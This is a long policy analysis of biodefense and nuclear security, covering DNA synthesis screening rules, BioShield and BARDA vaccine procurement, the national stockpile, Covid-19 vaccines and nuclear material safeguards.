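The anthrax failure has a second explanation. Geneticists later found that a sample from the site matched a harmless strain used to vaccinate animals. With a dangerous strain, the sect might have killed people despite its other mistakes, so the case also supports controls on collections. Poor organization alone can't explain why the biological program failed, because the same sect, with the same leader and the same secrecy, made sarin that killed people in two cities. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who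 interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 study, thought the difference came partly from who was in charge. A capable chemist ran the sarin work, while the head of the biological program had little relevant training.

The usual objection to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is that the 2001 letters required no large organization, since one person working at night did it all if the FBI was right. But the FBI's suspect had spent 20 years learning to grow and handle anthrax in one of the best-equipped laboratories in the world, so the case doesn't show that an outsider could acquire the tacit knowledge needed to work alone. The letters also contained only small amounts of powder, and her argument is mainly about weapons that could kill large numbers.

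A government can't lock up skill the way it can lock up uranium. The nearest attempt was the International Science and Technology Center, which the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up in 1992 to pay former Soviet weapons scientists for civilian research. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed about 600 Russian scientists and reported in 2005 that roughly a fifth would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran. Those who had received Western grants were less willing. The survey didn't measure whether scientists actually took such jobs, but it is rare evidence that such a program can change what they are prepared to do.

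Each class of biology students adds to the number of skilled people, and commercial kits and services now do work that once took years to learn. AI may speed this up, although an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, two research organizations, found that chatbots often gave novices wrong advice in a 2025 laboratory trial, according to Homeland Security News Wire. Tacit knowledge probably explains much of why so few biological attacks have succeeded, but officials can do little to control it beyond vetting the people who already have it.

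### Smallpox, a scarce germ

Smallpox is the germ that governments have come closest to controlling the way they control plutonium. The last natural case occurred in 1977, and the following year virus that escaped from a British university laboratory killed a medical photographer. Under pressure from the World Health Organization (WHO), laboratories then destroyed or surrendered their samples, and by 1984 only the two official collections remained, at the CDC in Atlanta and in Moscow. Russia later moved its samples to Siberia. WHO teams regularly inspect both collections.

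The United States bought enough smallpox vaccine for everyone, even though the known virus was kept at only two sites. In November 2001 the Department of Health and Human Services ordered the last 155 million doses it needed, for $428 million, and BioShield later bought a newer vaccine for people who can't safely take the older type. This spending makes denial look more neglected than it was, because guarding two sites costs very little. A decision made before the 2001 attacks shows more clearly that the United States was willing to keep a scarce and deadly material for the sake of better treatment. WHO's members had planned to destroy the remaining virus in June 1999, but that spring President Clinton decided to keep the American collection, after a scientific panel advised that developing new drugs would require live virus.

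Defenders of the scarcity explanation can point out that uncounted samples did exist. In July 2014 government scientists clearing out a storage room near Washington found six forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, two of which contained live virus. Destroying the official collections would not have eliminated vials like these. This is a good argument for buying vaccine, but it implies that scarcity can settle policy only when officials are confident that the count is complete. They were just as unsure of the count of Soviet uranium, so the existence of a vaccine explains the choice better than scarcity does. Smallpox is only one disease, though, and unusual in having had an effective vaccine for two centuries.

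Advances in DNA synthesis have since made scarcity matter less. In 2002 researchers in New York announced that they had built poliovirus from chemically made DNA, without using a natural sample. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had used purchased DNA to rebuild horsepox, a relative of smallpox that seems to have vanished from nature. This work required expert knowledge. Kathleen Vogel, who studies how scientists work, found that the polio experiment depended on craft skills that the laboratory had developed over many years. But guarding stored samples no longer blocks every route to a virus. In 2004 Congress made it a crime, with a minimum sentence of 25 years, to produce or possess the smallpox virus outside the official collections.

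The government ordered the smallpox vaccine before both experiments, so synthesis can't explain why it chose mitigation in 2001. Synthesis does make that choice look wiser in retrospect, and it shifts the question of control from stored samples to the companies that make DNA.

### Ordered DNA

Laboratories order DNA by sending a company the sequence of chemical letters they want. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, by Jason Gammack, a DNA company executive, describes how these orders are checked. The company compares the order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. The check therefore resembles a customs inspection more than a ban, since a vaccine researcher with a good reason can still get the DNA.

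Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, call synthetic DNA "an outstanding biotech governance chokepoint." They work for Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, so they have a stake in the claim. Their 2030 targets include having more than 80% of the companies that sell DNA or synthesizers screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers able to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. The 80% goal is modest by the standards of uranium control, where one unguarded site could supply a bomb. Screening also controls only one route, since an attacker could instead obtain a natural or stolen organism, but it is especially valuable for viruses no longer found in nature.

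The government was slow to adopt screening of DNA synthesis orders. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes a progression of reactive steps by companies and officials after the polio experiment. One prompt came in 2006, when Guardian journalists had a piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a home address (IFP, *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*). A federal advisory board recommended screening the next year. The Department of Health and Human Services issued the first comprehensive federal guidance in 2010, according to AEI's opinion article *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*.

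That guidance was voluntary. The department revised it in 2023, partly because benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, were becoming common (Federal Register 2023). Many leading companies had meanwhile agreed on a shared protocol, but Gammack calls the result "largely an honor system." Careful checking costs a company money and sometimes means refusing an order, which a competitor that skips the checks may then win.

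In April 2024 the Biden administration began using federal research money to promote screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. Under the framework described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, scientists with federal life-science grants would have to buy these materials only from companies that screened. In May 2025 President Trump told officials to revise or replace the framework, and they missed his deadline by 15 months.

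### The American rule of November 2026

The White House issued the replacement on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* summarizes the main terms. Anyone receiving federal life-science funding, including through a subgrant, may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.

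A grantee who breaks the rule can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. Government testers will also try to get dangerous orders past the suppliers' software, whereas the 2024 framework relied on companies to vouch for themselves.

The government is phasing the rule in over 340 days, so it takes full effect in October 2027. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of a report in *Science*, collects reactions from specialists, which were mostly favorable but cautious. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected the rule to make misuse harder. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that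 it covers only new synthesizers, not those already in laboratories, and that scientists can alter organisms without ordering DNA. She considered screening necessary but wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, whether the next pandemic is natural or deliberate.

Screening software also goes out of date. In October 2025 researchers reported in *Science* that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could get past the software in computer tests, according to the Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. They did not show that the designs would have been dangerous, and the screening companies issued fixes before the paper appeared. Uranium inspectors don't have this problem, because the material they look for doesn't change.

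### Buyers without federal money

The largest gap is that the rule does not cover purchases by privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. Many suppliers serve both covered and uncovered customers and may find it simplest to screen everyone, but they are not required to. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A later administration could also rewrite the policy without asking Congress.

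Two bills in Congress would go further. Senator Tom Cotton introduced S. 3741 on January 29, 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, and would create a testing program at NIST, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). A House bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced on August 31 and referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the session that begins in January 2027, which suggests that it does not expect either to become law before then. California legislators have considered a similar state requirement.

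Companies support these bills, whereas in 2001 drug and biotechnology firms helped defeat the inspection protocol. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA, signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Inspections could have revealed a company's secrets, whereas screening rules would make its competitors bear costs that it already bears. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists industry support among the reasons for the policy's momentum but warns of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

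The delay fits the political explanation better than the physical one. Companies could have checked orders for most of the 24 years between the polio experiment and the November rule, and checking costs little compared with developing a vaccine. But until the rule, no agency had both the authority and the will to make companies do it.

### Rules in Europe

European governments have not gone much further. Britain's October 2024 guidance for companies that sell synthetic DNA and scientists who buy it recommends checks on orders and customers but has no legal force. Britain's 2001 pathogen law is binding and covers listed organisms and some of their genetic material, but it places duties on the laboratory, not on the company that sells the DNA.

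The European Union already requires a license to export genetic material from certain pathogens, but the requirement does not cover sales within the Union. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require sellers of synthesizers and of DNA sequences of concern to check their customers and report suspicious requests. The European Parliament and the member governments must approve the Act before it can take effect. Unlike the November rule, it would apply regardless of who paid for the research.

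The American rule may influence European companies sooner, because a supplier in Germany or Britain that wants to sell to federally funded American laboratories will have to meet its terms. Hopkins expects this kind of market pressure to spread screening abroad without a treaty, so Washington would not have to return to the negotiations among dozens of governments that it abandoned in 2001.

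## What the vaccine and drug purchases delivered

The United States has done little to control DNA orders and laboratory access, and how risky that is depends partly on how well its vaccines and drugs work. The purchasing programs are about two decades old, and doctors have used their products in several natural outbreaks but never after a large attack.

### How Project BioShield works

The Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield* (2007) distinguishes between development risk, the chance that a drug fails in testing, and market risk, the chance that it works but nobody buys it. Market risk is high when governments are almost the only customers. BioShield took over most of the market risk and left the development risk with the company.

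A purchase begins at the Department of Homeland Security, which consults 30 to 40 specialists about an agent. The secretary then decides whether the agent poses a "material threat" to national security. That decision allows the government to spend BioShield money on countermeasures against the agent, but it doesn't rank the agent against others or commit the government to a purchase. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) estimates what an attack would do to public health and checks whether an effective product already exists. If none does, HHS sets a requirement for one, specifying the dose, how patients take the product, how well it must work and how many doses the country needs. Under the 2004 law the president also had to approve each purchase, a job Bush delegated to his budget director.

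HHS could sign a contract up to eight years before it expected delivery. The contract fixed a quantity and a price, and the government paid once the company delivered a product that met the requirement. If the company missed its deadline, HHS could cancel without paying.

Congress funded BioShield in advance so that companies wouldn't have to rely on ten annual budgets. In October 2003 it provided $5.6 billion for fiscal years 2004 to 2013, with up to $890 million available in the first year and up to $3.4 billion by the end of fiscal year 2008. Congress could still take money back, and by 2007 it had removed $25 million. Since the reserve fund expired, BioShield has depended on yearly votes, so companies have less assurance of funding than before.

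The BioShield Act also let the FDA authorize unapproved products in an emergency. This provision was important to BioShield's first contractor and, 16 years later, to the Covid-19 vaccines.

### The VaxGen contract

The United States licensed the anthrax vaccine BioThrax in 1970. The full schedule was six doses over 18 months, followed by a yearly booster, which suited soldiers better than the residents of a city under attack. After the anthrax letters, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) looked for a vaccine that needed no more than three doses. In 2002 and 2003 it gave development contracts to Avecia, a British company, and VaxGen, a small Californian one. Both planned to use a single anthrax protein made by genetic engineering.

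On November 4, 2004, HHS awarded VaxGen the first BioShield contract. The contract was worth $877.5 million for 75 million doses, or $11.70 each, with 25 million doses due within two years. VaxGen was at least a year from finishing the second stage of human trials, which tests dose and safety in larger groups.

HHS ended its BioShield contract with VaxGen in December 2006 without receiving a usable dose. Rhodes (2007), GAO's chief technologist, explained the failure to a Senate committee in *Project BioShield*. GAO's first criticism was that HHS had bought too early. HHS officials put the chance of success at 80% to 90%, while a key VaxGen official told GAO that the company's own estimate was 10% to 15%. HHS had no objective way to judge how mature a product was, and its officials said they had felt a sense of urgency. NIAID's staff thought it was too soon for a BioShield purchase. After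 HHS signed, NIAID canceled some of the remaining steps in its own contracts with VaxGen, which made on-time delivery even less likely.

GAO also blamed VaxGen for accepting terms it probably couldn't meet. The company never had more than 120 employees, lost important ones, and lacked expertise in keeping a vaccine stable in storage. Since HHS would pay only on delivery, VaxGen had to find investors to fund any extra development work. The law allowed an advance of up to 10% of the contract, but HHS refused VaxGen's request for one. NIAID brought in outside experts on the stability problem. Its officials later said VaxGen had turned down an offer of funded help, while VaxGen said NIAID had declined to pay for the work the experts recommended.

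The third cause was confusion about what the government wanted. FDA published its draft guidance on emergency use seven months after the award. NIAID had assumed that a product for the stockpile needed to be about 30% of the way to a full license, and it read the new guidance as requiring 85% to 90%. HHS had meanwhile bought 10 million doses of BioThrax as a stopgap. The BioShield Act allows emergency use of an unapproved product only if there is no adequate approved one, so doctors would now use VaxGen's vaccine only after the BioThrax ran out. VaxGen believed this raised the standard it had to meet.

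In May 2006 HHS gave the company two more years to deliver the vaccine. That November FDA blocked its next trial because the data didn't show that the vaccine would stay stable, and HHS cancelled the contract a month later. Payment on delivery had protected the government's money, as Congress intended, but the country had waited two years for a vaccine it never received. Other biotechnology companies told GAO that they now doubted whether the government could clearly specify what it wanted to buy.

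### The cost of vaccine that expires

BioThrax was a working product, so its problems better represent the ordinary cost of a stockpile. By early 2007, three batches worth more than $12 million had expired, and 28 more, bought for about $123 million, were due to expire in 2008. Rhodes warned that losses could exceed $100 million a year for as long as that stock lasted.

Anthrax vaccine expires, so HHS had to keep buying it to maintain a stockpile. In September 2007 it ordered another 18.75 million doses for up to $448 million, or about $24 each, to keep a reserve of 10 million doses through 2011, according to CIDRAP's *GAO critiques anthrax vaccine procurement, management* (2007). That was roughly twice VaxGen's price per dose.

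As a partial remedy, GAO proposed that the Pentagon, which was vaccinating troops with the same product, use the oldest doses from the civilian stockpile and let HHS replace them with fresh ones. The two departments agreed in March 2008. HHS rejected GAO's advice to destroy the expired batches and kept them in case of need, although FDA rules prohibited their use. In its follow-up to *Project Bioshield* (2007), GAO also noted that HHS had not done enough to ensure that it would define its requirements at the start of future purchases. Few other stockpile products have a large user like the Army, so the rotation arrangement is hard to copy.

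### Paying before delivery

In December 2006, the same month that HHS ended its contract with VaxGen, Congress passed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act. The act created BARDA and allowed BioShield to pay up to half the value of a contract as a company reached agreed milestones, before the company delivered any product. The government thus took on part of the development risk as well as the market risk, so it now loses money when a product fails.

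The new arrangement produced a better anthrax vaccine. In July 2023, almost 19 years after the VaxGen award, the FDA approved Cyfendus, which adds an immune-boosting ingredient to the older vaccine and requires two doses, two weeks apart.

### Products and their use in outbreaks

By January 2026 BARDA had supported 109 FDA approvals, licenses and clearances, according to ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee*. Fewer than 109 are new defenses against attack, because the figure includes diagnostic tests, new uses for existing products, and products for pandemic flu and other natural diseases, some of them paid for with emergency money. BioShield has invested in 39 products since 2007. ASPR says in one place that 27 of these have reached the stockpile or a reserve kept by the manufacturer, and in another that 34 have. By either count, most of the products BioShield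 backed were stockpiled or held in reserve, which is a good result after the VaxGen failure.

Doctors have used two BioShield vaccines and six treatments in recent emergencies. The largest test came in 2022, when mpox, a milder relative of smallpox, spread across the United States. Health officials had Jynneos, a vaccine BioShield had bought in case of a smallpox attack, and studies found that two doses were 66% to 89% effective.

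Supply was a much bigger problem than the vaccine's performance. The government had owned about 20 million doses but let them expire, partly while it waited for a freeze-dried version that would keep longer. When the outbreak began, it had only a few thousand usable doses in the country. Hundreds of thousands more were held in Denmark until the FDA finished inspecting the plant that had filled the vials. By the time clinics had plenty of doses, cases were already falling, partly because the men most at risk had changed their behavior.

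Tecovirimat, an antiviral pill that BioShield had also bought for smallpox, healed mpox sores no faster than a placebo in trials reported in 2024 from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and several other countries. The FDA had approved it for smallpox in 2018 based largely on animal experiments, as it had approved filgrastim for radiation injuries. The drug may still work against smallpox, but many countermeasures rest on the same kind of evidence, and the mpox trials were a rare chance to check one in patients with a related disease.

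The other emergencies were small. In April 2015 home-canned potatoes at a church meal in Ohio gave 29 people botulism, a paralysis caused by a bacterial toxin. Doctors treated 25 patients with antitoxin from the stockpile, and one person died. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) describes several later cases. In 2024 a Louisiana patient with a rare form of anthrax that affects welders recovered after treatment that included antitoxin from the stockpile. In September 2025, when Ebola broke out in Congo, the United States supplied tests and an antibody treatment that BARDA had helped develop. The outbreak ended after 64 cases and 45 deaths.

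Ethiopia confirmed an outbreak of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, on November 14, 2025. HHS approved the release of up to 2,500 doses of an experimental vaccine, and the first batch arrived within about three weeks. Doctors vaccinated 527 people in a trial, which stopped because there were no new cases. The delivery was impressively fast, but ordinary tracing and isolation of patients probably ended the outbreak before the vaccine could have made much difference.

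These cases support Chyba's argument that defenses against attack also help with natural disease. They provide less evidence of how those defenses would work in an attack on a city, where tens of thousands of people might need the same drug in the same week.

### The stockpile in 2009 and 2020

Pandemics have tested the stockpile at that scale. During the H1N1 flu pandemic of 2009, the government carried out the largest deployment in the stockpile's history and sent out 85 million N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that filter most airborne particles. The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished* reports that manufacturers urged the government that year to restock immediately. The vaccine took longer to arrive than the masks. Clinics received their first doses in October, six months after the virus appeared, and most of the supply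 came after the autumn wave had peaked.

The government never rebuilt the mask reserve it drew on in 2009. It had about 13 million N95 respirators when Covid-19 arrived, according to Fortune (2020), or 15% of the number it had handed out in 2009. Health officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023) found that staff followed their procedures and effectively distributed the supplies they had, but didn't have nearly enough. Hospitals and suppliers kept small inventories and relied on foreign factories, which could not meet worldwide demand. The government's plans had concentrated on flu and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The stockpile's budget also had not grown with its duties.

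With about $600 million a year, officials deliberately put lifesaving drugs ahead of masks, according to The Fiscal Times' *Number of the Day* (2020), which cites the Washington Post. This was reasonable in one respect, since hospitals can buy masks in a normal year and nobody sells smallpox vaccine to the public. But it also reflected the old priorities of biodefense. Between FY2015 and FY2021, HHS committed nearly $5 billion of its regular funds to countermeasures for the stockpile, most of it for anthrax and smallpox, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022). The New York Times reported in 2021 that anthrax vaccine from a single company, Emergent BioSolutions, had accounted for almost half of the stockpile's budget for most of the previous decade.

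GAO found that the stockpile had most of the types of product that government experts recommended but often not the recommended amounts, even for the threats that received priority. HHS officials blamed the budget for the shortfalls and acknowledged the risk.

HHS spent $6.1 billion of emergency Covid-19 relief funds on supplies for the stockpile, mostly ventilators and protective equipment. By October 2020 the stockpile held eight times as many N95 respirators as before the pandemic, according to HHS's *Building a More Resilient Strategic National Stockpile*. Its total inventory was worth about $8 billion before 2020 and $11.9 billion in FY2025.

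ASPR has since begun to shrink parts of the operation. In 2025 it closed two warehouses that had held protective equipment and ended the 12-hour packages like those sent to New York on September 11, 2001. It is encouraging states to build their own reserves, which would put supplies closer to patients but may leave poor states with small reserves.

### The Covid-19 vaccines

The best evidence for relying on countermeasures is the speed of the Covid-19 vaccines. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on January 10, 2020, U.S. time. Within three days, researchers at the National Institutes of Health and Moderna had settled on a vaccine design. The first volunteer received a dose on March 16. The FDA authorized a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on December 11 and Moderna's a week later, both under the emergency powers in the BioShield Act. In trials with more than 70,000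 volunteers in total, each vaccine prevented about 95% of symptomatic cases.

Both are mRNA vaccines, which carry genetic instructions that cause the body's own cells to make a harmless piece of the virus. To target a new virus, the manufacturer changes the instructions and keeps most of the process the same. Before those 11 months, scientists had also spent years studying a related coronavirus, MERS, and had worked out how to hold its surface protein in the shape that provokes the best immune response.

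Operation Warp Speed, which began in May 2020, paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so companies could test and manufacture at the same time, steps they normally take in sequence. Moderna, which had never sold a product, needed cash during development, and BARDA gave it nearly $1 billion. Pfizer declined American development money and signed a contract in July for 100 million doses at $1.95 billion, payable only after FDA authorization and delivery. Those terms resemble VaxGen's, but a promise to buy was enough for Pfizer because it could afford to spend about $2 billion of its own and its partner BioNTech had support from the German government.

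The government also divided its support among several vaccines. By the end of February 2021, FDA had authorized three of the six that Warp Speed backed most heavily, but two others never reached American patients outside trials. If the government had chosen a single supplier, as HHS effectively did in 2004, it could easily have chosen one of those two.

Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths worldwide in the first year of vaccination, which began in December 2020. That was 63% of the 31.4 million deaths that would have occurred without them. The estimate comes from a model and depends on assumptions about how the virus would have spread. But by December 14, 2020, when the United States began vaccinating people outside trials, Covid-19 had killed about 300,000 people there.

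An attack could be harder to deal with than Covid-19 in two ways. A more lethal or faster-spreading germ would do more of its damage before a vaccine arrived. The Covid-19 trials also finished quickly because many volunteers were catching the virus, but researchers would have no such trial population for a disease like anthrax, which doesn't spread between people. Doctors could start earlier, though, if they had a tested vaccine for a related germ, as the work on MERS suggests.

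### Agents without a product

BioShield was originally designed to buy particular products for particular threats, and its coverage has gaps. Homeland Security declared Marburg virus a material threat in September 2006, but twenty years later there is still no licensed vaccine or drug for it. The approved Ebola products work against only one species of the virus, Zaire. In July 2026, during an outbreak in Africa, BARDA was planning to begin work on products for another species, Bundibugyo.

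BioShield can fund countermeasures only against agents that Homeland Security has declared material threats, and there are now 17. No coronavirus was on the list in 2020, so Congress had to pay for the Covid-19 vaccines through emergency laws. In FY2026 BARDA had $10 million set aside for "Disease X," a name for an unknown future disease. The president's FY2027 budget request drops that funding, although BARDA would still fund some technologies that companies could adapt to new threats.

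### Delivery and refusal

A stockpiled drug helps only the people who take it. Federal officials send supplies to the states, and state and local health departments must get them to patients. In 2001, under half of the people exposed to the anthrax letters finished their antibiotics.

People's refusal to be vaccinated can be a larger problem than distributing the vaccine. In December 2002 President Bush announced a plan to vaccinate around 500,000 health workers against smallpox before any attack. Fewer than 40,000 took part, partly because the vaccine had dangerous side effects and many doubted that an attack was likely. During the Covid-19 pandemic the vaccine was free and the disease was widespread, yet by May 2023 about 30% of Americans had not completed the initial course. Researchers at Brown University estimated that vaccinating every adult would have prevented more than 300,000 American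 deaths between January 2021 and April 2022.

These limits multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 70% chance the government has a product for the agent an attacker uses. Officials get it in time to 80% of the people who need it, 70% of those people take it, and it works in 85% of them. Each step looks fairly good, but on average mitigation removes only 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.85, or about a third, of the harm.

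If mitigation prevented 33% of the loss instead of 60%, it alone would cut the biological loss in the earlier model from 100 to 67, hardly better than the 70 that denial achieved alone. Adding denial to mitigation would then save 20 points instead of 12. Nobody knows the true percentages for any real agent, but mitigation probably works much better against anthrax, which ordinary antibiotics treat, than against an engineered virus. The heavy reliance on medicine is therefore easiest to defend for anthrax, the threat that led Congress to pay for it.

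### The budget that officials say they need

In July 2026 ASPR published a budget plan covering FY2025 to FY2029 for the HHS agencies that develop, approve and store countermeasures. Officials estimated that the agencies would need $66.9 billion over the five years. Funding at the level the administration had proposed for FY2026 would fall $33.5 billion short. ASPR wrote that appropriations had "never been sufficient" to meet all the government's requirements.

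Most of the shortfall is at BARDA. ASPR's plan would raise BARDA's funding, including BioShield and pandemic flu, from $1.8 billion in FY2026 to $13.7 billion in FY2027. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reported this as a request, but the plan is what ASPR calls "professional judgement," made without regard to competing priorities. The president's FY2027 request for the same programs is about $1.8 billion, including staff costs. The shortfall is also somewhat overstated, because Congress gave BARDA and the stockpile more in FY2026 than the administration had proposed. Using the enacted amounts would reduce it by about $2 billion.

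The stockpile's problem is smaller but harder to postpone. As FDA approves BioShield products, the stockpile takes over the cost of replacing them, and ASPR says its budget has not kept pace. It expects up to 13 products to make this move by FY2029. A table in the plan shows the cost of replacing them rising from $126 million in FY2025 to $947 million in FY2029, nearly as much as the stockpile's whole FY2026 budget of $1 billion. (The text of the plan gives a total of $854 million for the move, which doesn't fit the table's five-year total of $2.8 billion.)

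The most expensive item is Leukine, a bone marrow drug for radiation injuries, at $605 million over the five years. ASPR warned that if the stockpile can't buy products that have no commercial market, manufacturers may stop making them, and the government would lose what it spent on development. Each product that BioShield helps get approved therefore adds to the government's purchasing costs.

The plan also moves away from buying one product for each agent. About 65% of the estimated need is for naturally emerging diseases and for technologies that would work against many threats. These technologies alone account for $22.5 billion, compared with $1.4 billion for anthrax and $2.3 billion for smallpox. They include drugs that treat whole families of viruses, tests that can identify an unknown germ, and vaccine methods that companies can quickly adapt.

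Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations told CIDRAP that the plan lacks a cohesive strategy and that divided responsibility keeps the agencies from setting clear priorities. The $66.9 billion estimate also leaves out much of the preparation the country would need to receive and use the products.

### The canceled mRNA projects

The administration had already abandoned much of its work on mRNA, the method behind the fastest Covid-19 vaccines. In May 2025 HHS canceled Moderna contracts worth up to about $766 million for vaccines against bird flu and other pandemic flu viruses. On August 5 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced that BARDA would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

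Kennedy argued that mRNA vaccines don't protect effectively against respiratory infections such as Covid-19 and flu. He had a point about infection, because the Covid-19 vaccines' protection against it faded within months and new variants weakened it further. Protection against severe illness and death, which would matter most in an attack, was much stronger and lasted longer. The objection also doesn't apply to speed, which is the main reason to want mRNA vaccines for a germ that nobody has prepared for.

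HHS put $500 million instead into vaccines made from whole, chemically killed viruses. This long-established technique can be fast. China approved a killed-virus Covid-19 vaccine from the state company Sinopharm on December 30, 2020, less than three weeks after FDA authorized Pfizer's. Sinopharm reported 79% protection against symptomatic disease, lower than the mRNA vaccines achieved in their trials. Its method also requires growing the dangerous virus in bulk inside high-containment factories, which mRNA manufacturers avoid.

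## What control of bomb material delivered

The success of nuclear controls is harder to measure than that of a vaccine program, which can count doses and patients. A year without a stolen bomb could mean that the controls worked or that nobody was trying to steal one, so the evidence is indirect. Governments report how much bomb material they have removed and how much stolen material police have seized, and some states have obtained weapons despite the controls.

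### Limits on the plants

Control starts with the plants that make the material. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets its members enrich uranium and separate plutonium for peaceful purposes if they declare the work and accept inspection. A country can therefore legally come close to building a bomb, and other governments have tried to limit the number of these plants by different means.

Exporters coordinate through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In 2004, after describing how the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan had sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, President Bush asked the group to refuse enrichment and reprocessing (plutonium separation) technology to any country without a working full-scale plant. The suppliers never accepted a flat ban and in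 2011 agreed on conditions for buyers instead. The United Arab Emirates renounced both technologies in a 2009 agreement with Washington, but few countries have followed.

The level of enrichment matters because uranium gets easier to enrich as the level rises. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about seven are U-235. Removing 809 of the others leaves uranium enriched to 3.67%, a level suitable for power plants. Removing 965 gives 20%, removing 988 gives 60%, and removing 992 gives 90%. Real plants lose some U-235, but the pattern holds, so a country with uranium at 60% has done nearly all the work needed for weapons-grade material.

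### Accounting and inspection

IAEA inspectors check the operator's books against the material. Periodically the operator adds what arrived to the opening stock, subtracts what left, and compares the result with what is there. Inspectors weigh and sample some of the material themselves, and they wipe surfaces for dust that can reveal enrichment above the declared level. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras.

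Safeguards depend on timing as well as measurement, because a state might need only weeks to turn weapons-grade uranium or plutonium into bomb parts. The IAEA therefore generally aims to detect a diversion of this material within a month, a deadline it calls a timeliness goal. The longer the agency can't verify a stock, the greater the risk that it can't vouch for it (IAEA, 2025). If inspectors are absent too long, they lose what the agency calls "continuity of knowledge" (Al-Monitor, 2026) and can no longer connect the material they measured with what is there now.

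Accounting has limits even with full cooperation. A large reprocessing plant might separate 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. If its measurements are good to 1%, the books could be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, even if nothing had been stolen. In 2005 operators at Britain's THORP reprocessing plant discovered that a broken pipe had been leaking for months into a sealed chamber, releasing liquid that contained about 160 kg of plutonium. Cameras and seals partly make up for this weakness, but inspectors can watch only the places they know about. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret nuclear program, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places as well.

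### Guards and locks

Accounting can reveal that uranium is missing, but preventing its theft requires guards. No international body checks whether a country's guards are good enough. A treaty amendment that took effect in 2016 requires its members to protect nuclear material in domestic use and storage, but largely lets them decide how.

The United States paid for better security at Russian sites for two decades. Russia ended most of that work at the end of 2014, after the dispute over Crimea, so American officials can no longer see whether the equipment still works. In 1992, before the work began, an engineer at a plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kg of weapons-grade uranium a little at a time. He kept each theft within the losses the plant's bookkeeping allowed, and police caught him by chance while arresting his neighbors for something else.

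Rich countries have had failures too. In 2007 armed men broke into South Africa's Pelindaba site, which stored weapons-grade uranium. They shot a man in the emergency control center and left without any uranium. In 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached the wall of the building that held its highly enriched uranium. The United States had taken the uranium from Kazakhstan to Y-12 for safekeeping in 1994.

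### Removing the material

Removing highly enriched uranium (HEU) from a site means it no longer has to be guarded there. Many research reactors once ran on HEU because it packs more U-235 into a small core. Engineers can often switch them to uranium enriched to below 20% by using a denser fuel, which holds more uranium to make up for the lower enrichment. The supplier then takes back the old fuel.

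In August 2002 American, Russian and Serbian officials flew 48 kg of fresh HEU out of an institute near Belgrade. At 80% enrichment, it amounted to about one and a half significant quantities. In exchange, Serbia wanted the institute's spent fuel cleaned up. The American government lacked authority to pay for that, so the nonprofit NTI promised $5 million. Ukraine agreed in 2010 to give up its HEU, and the last of it left in March 2012. Some of it had been at an institute in Kharkiv that Russian forces shelled repeatedly after the 2022 invasion.

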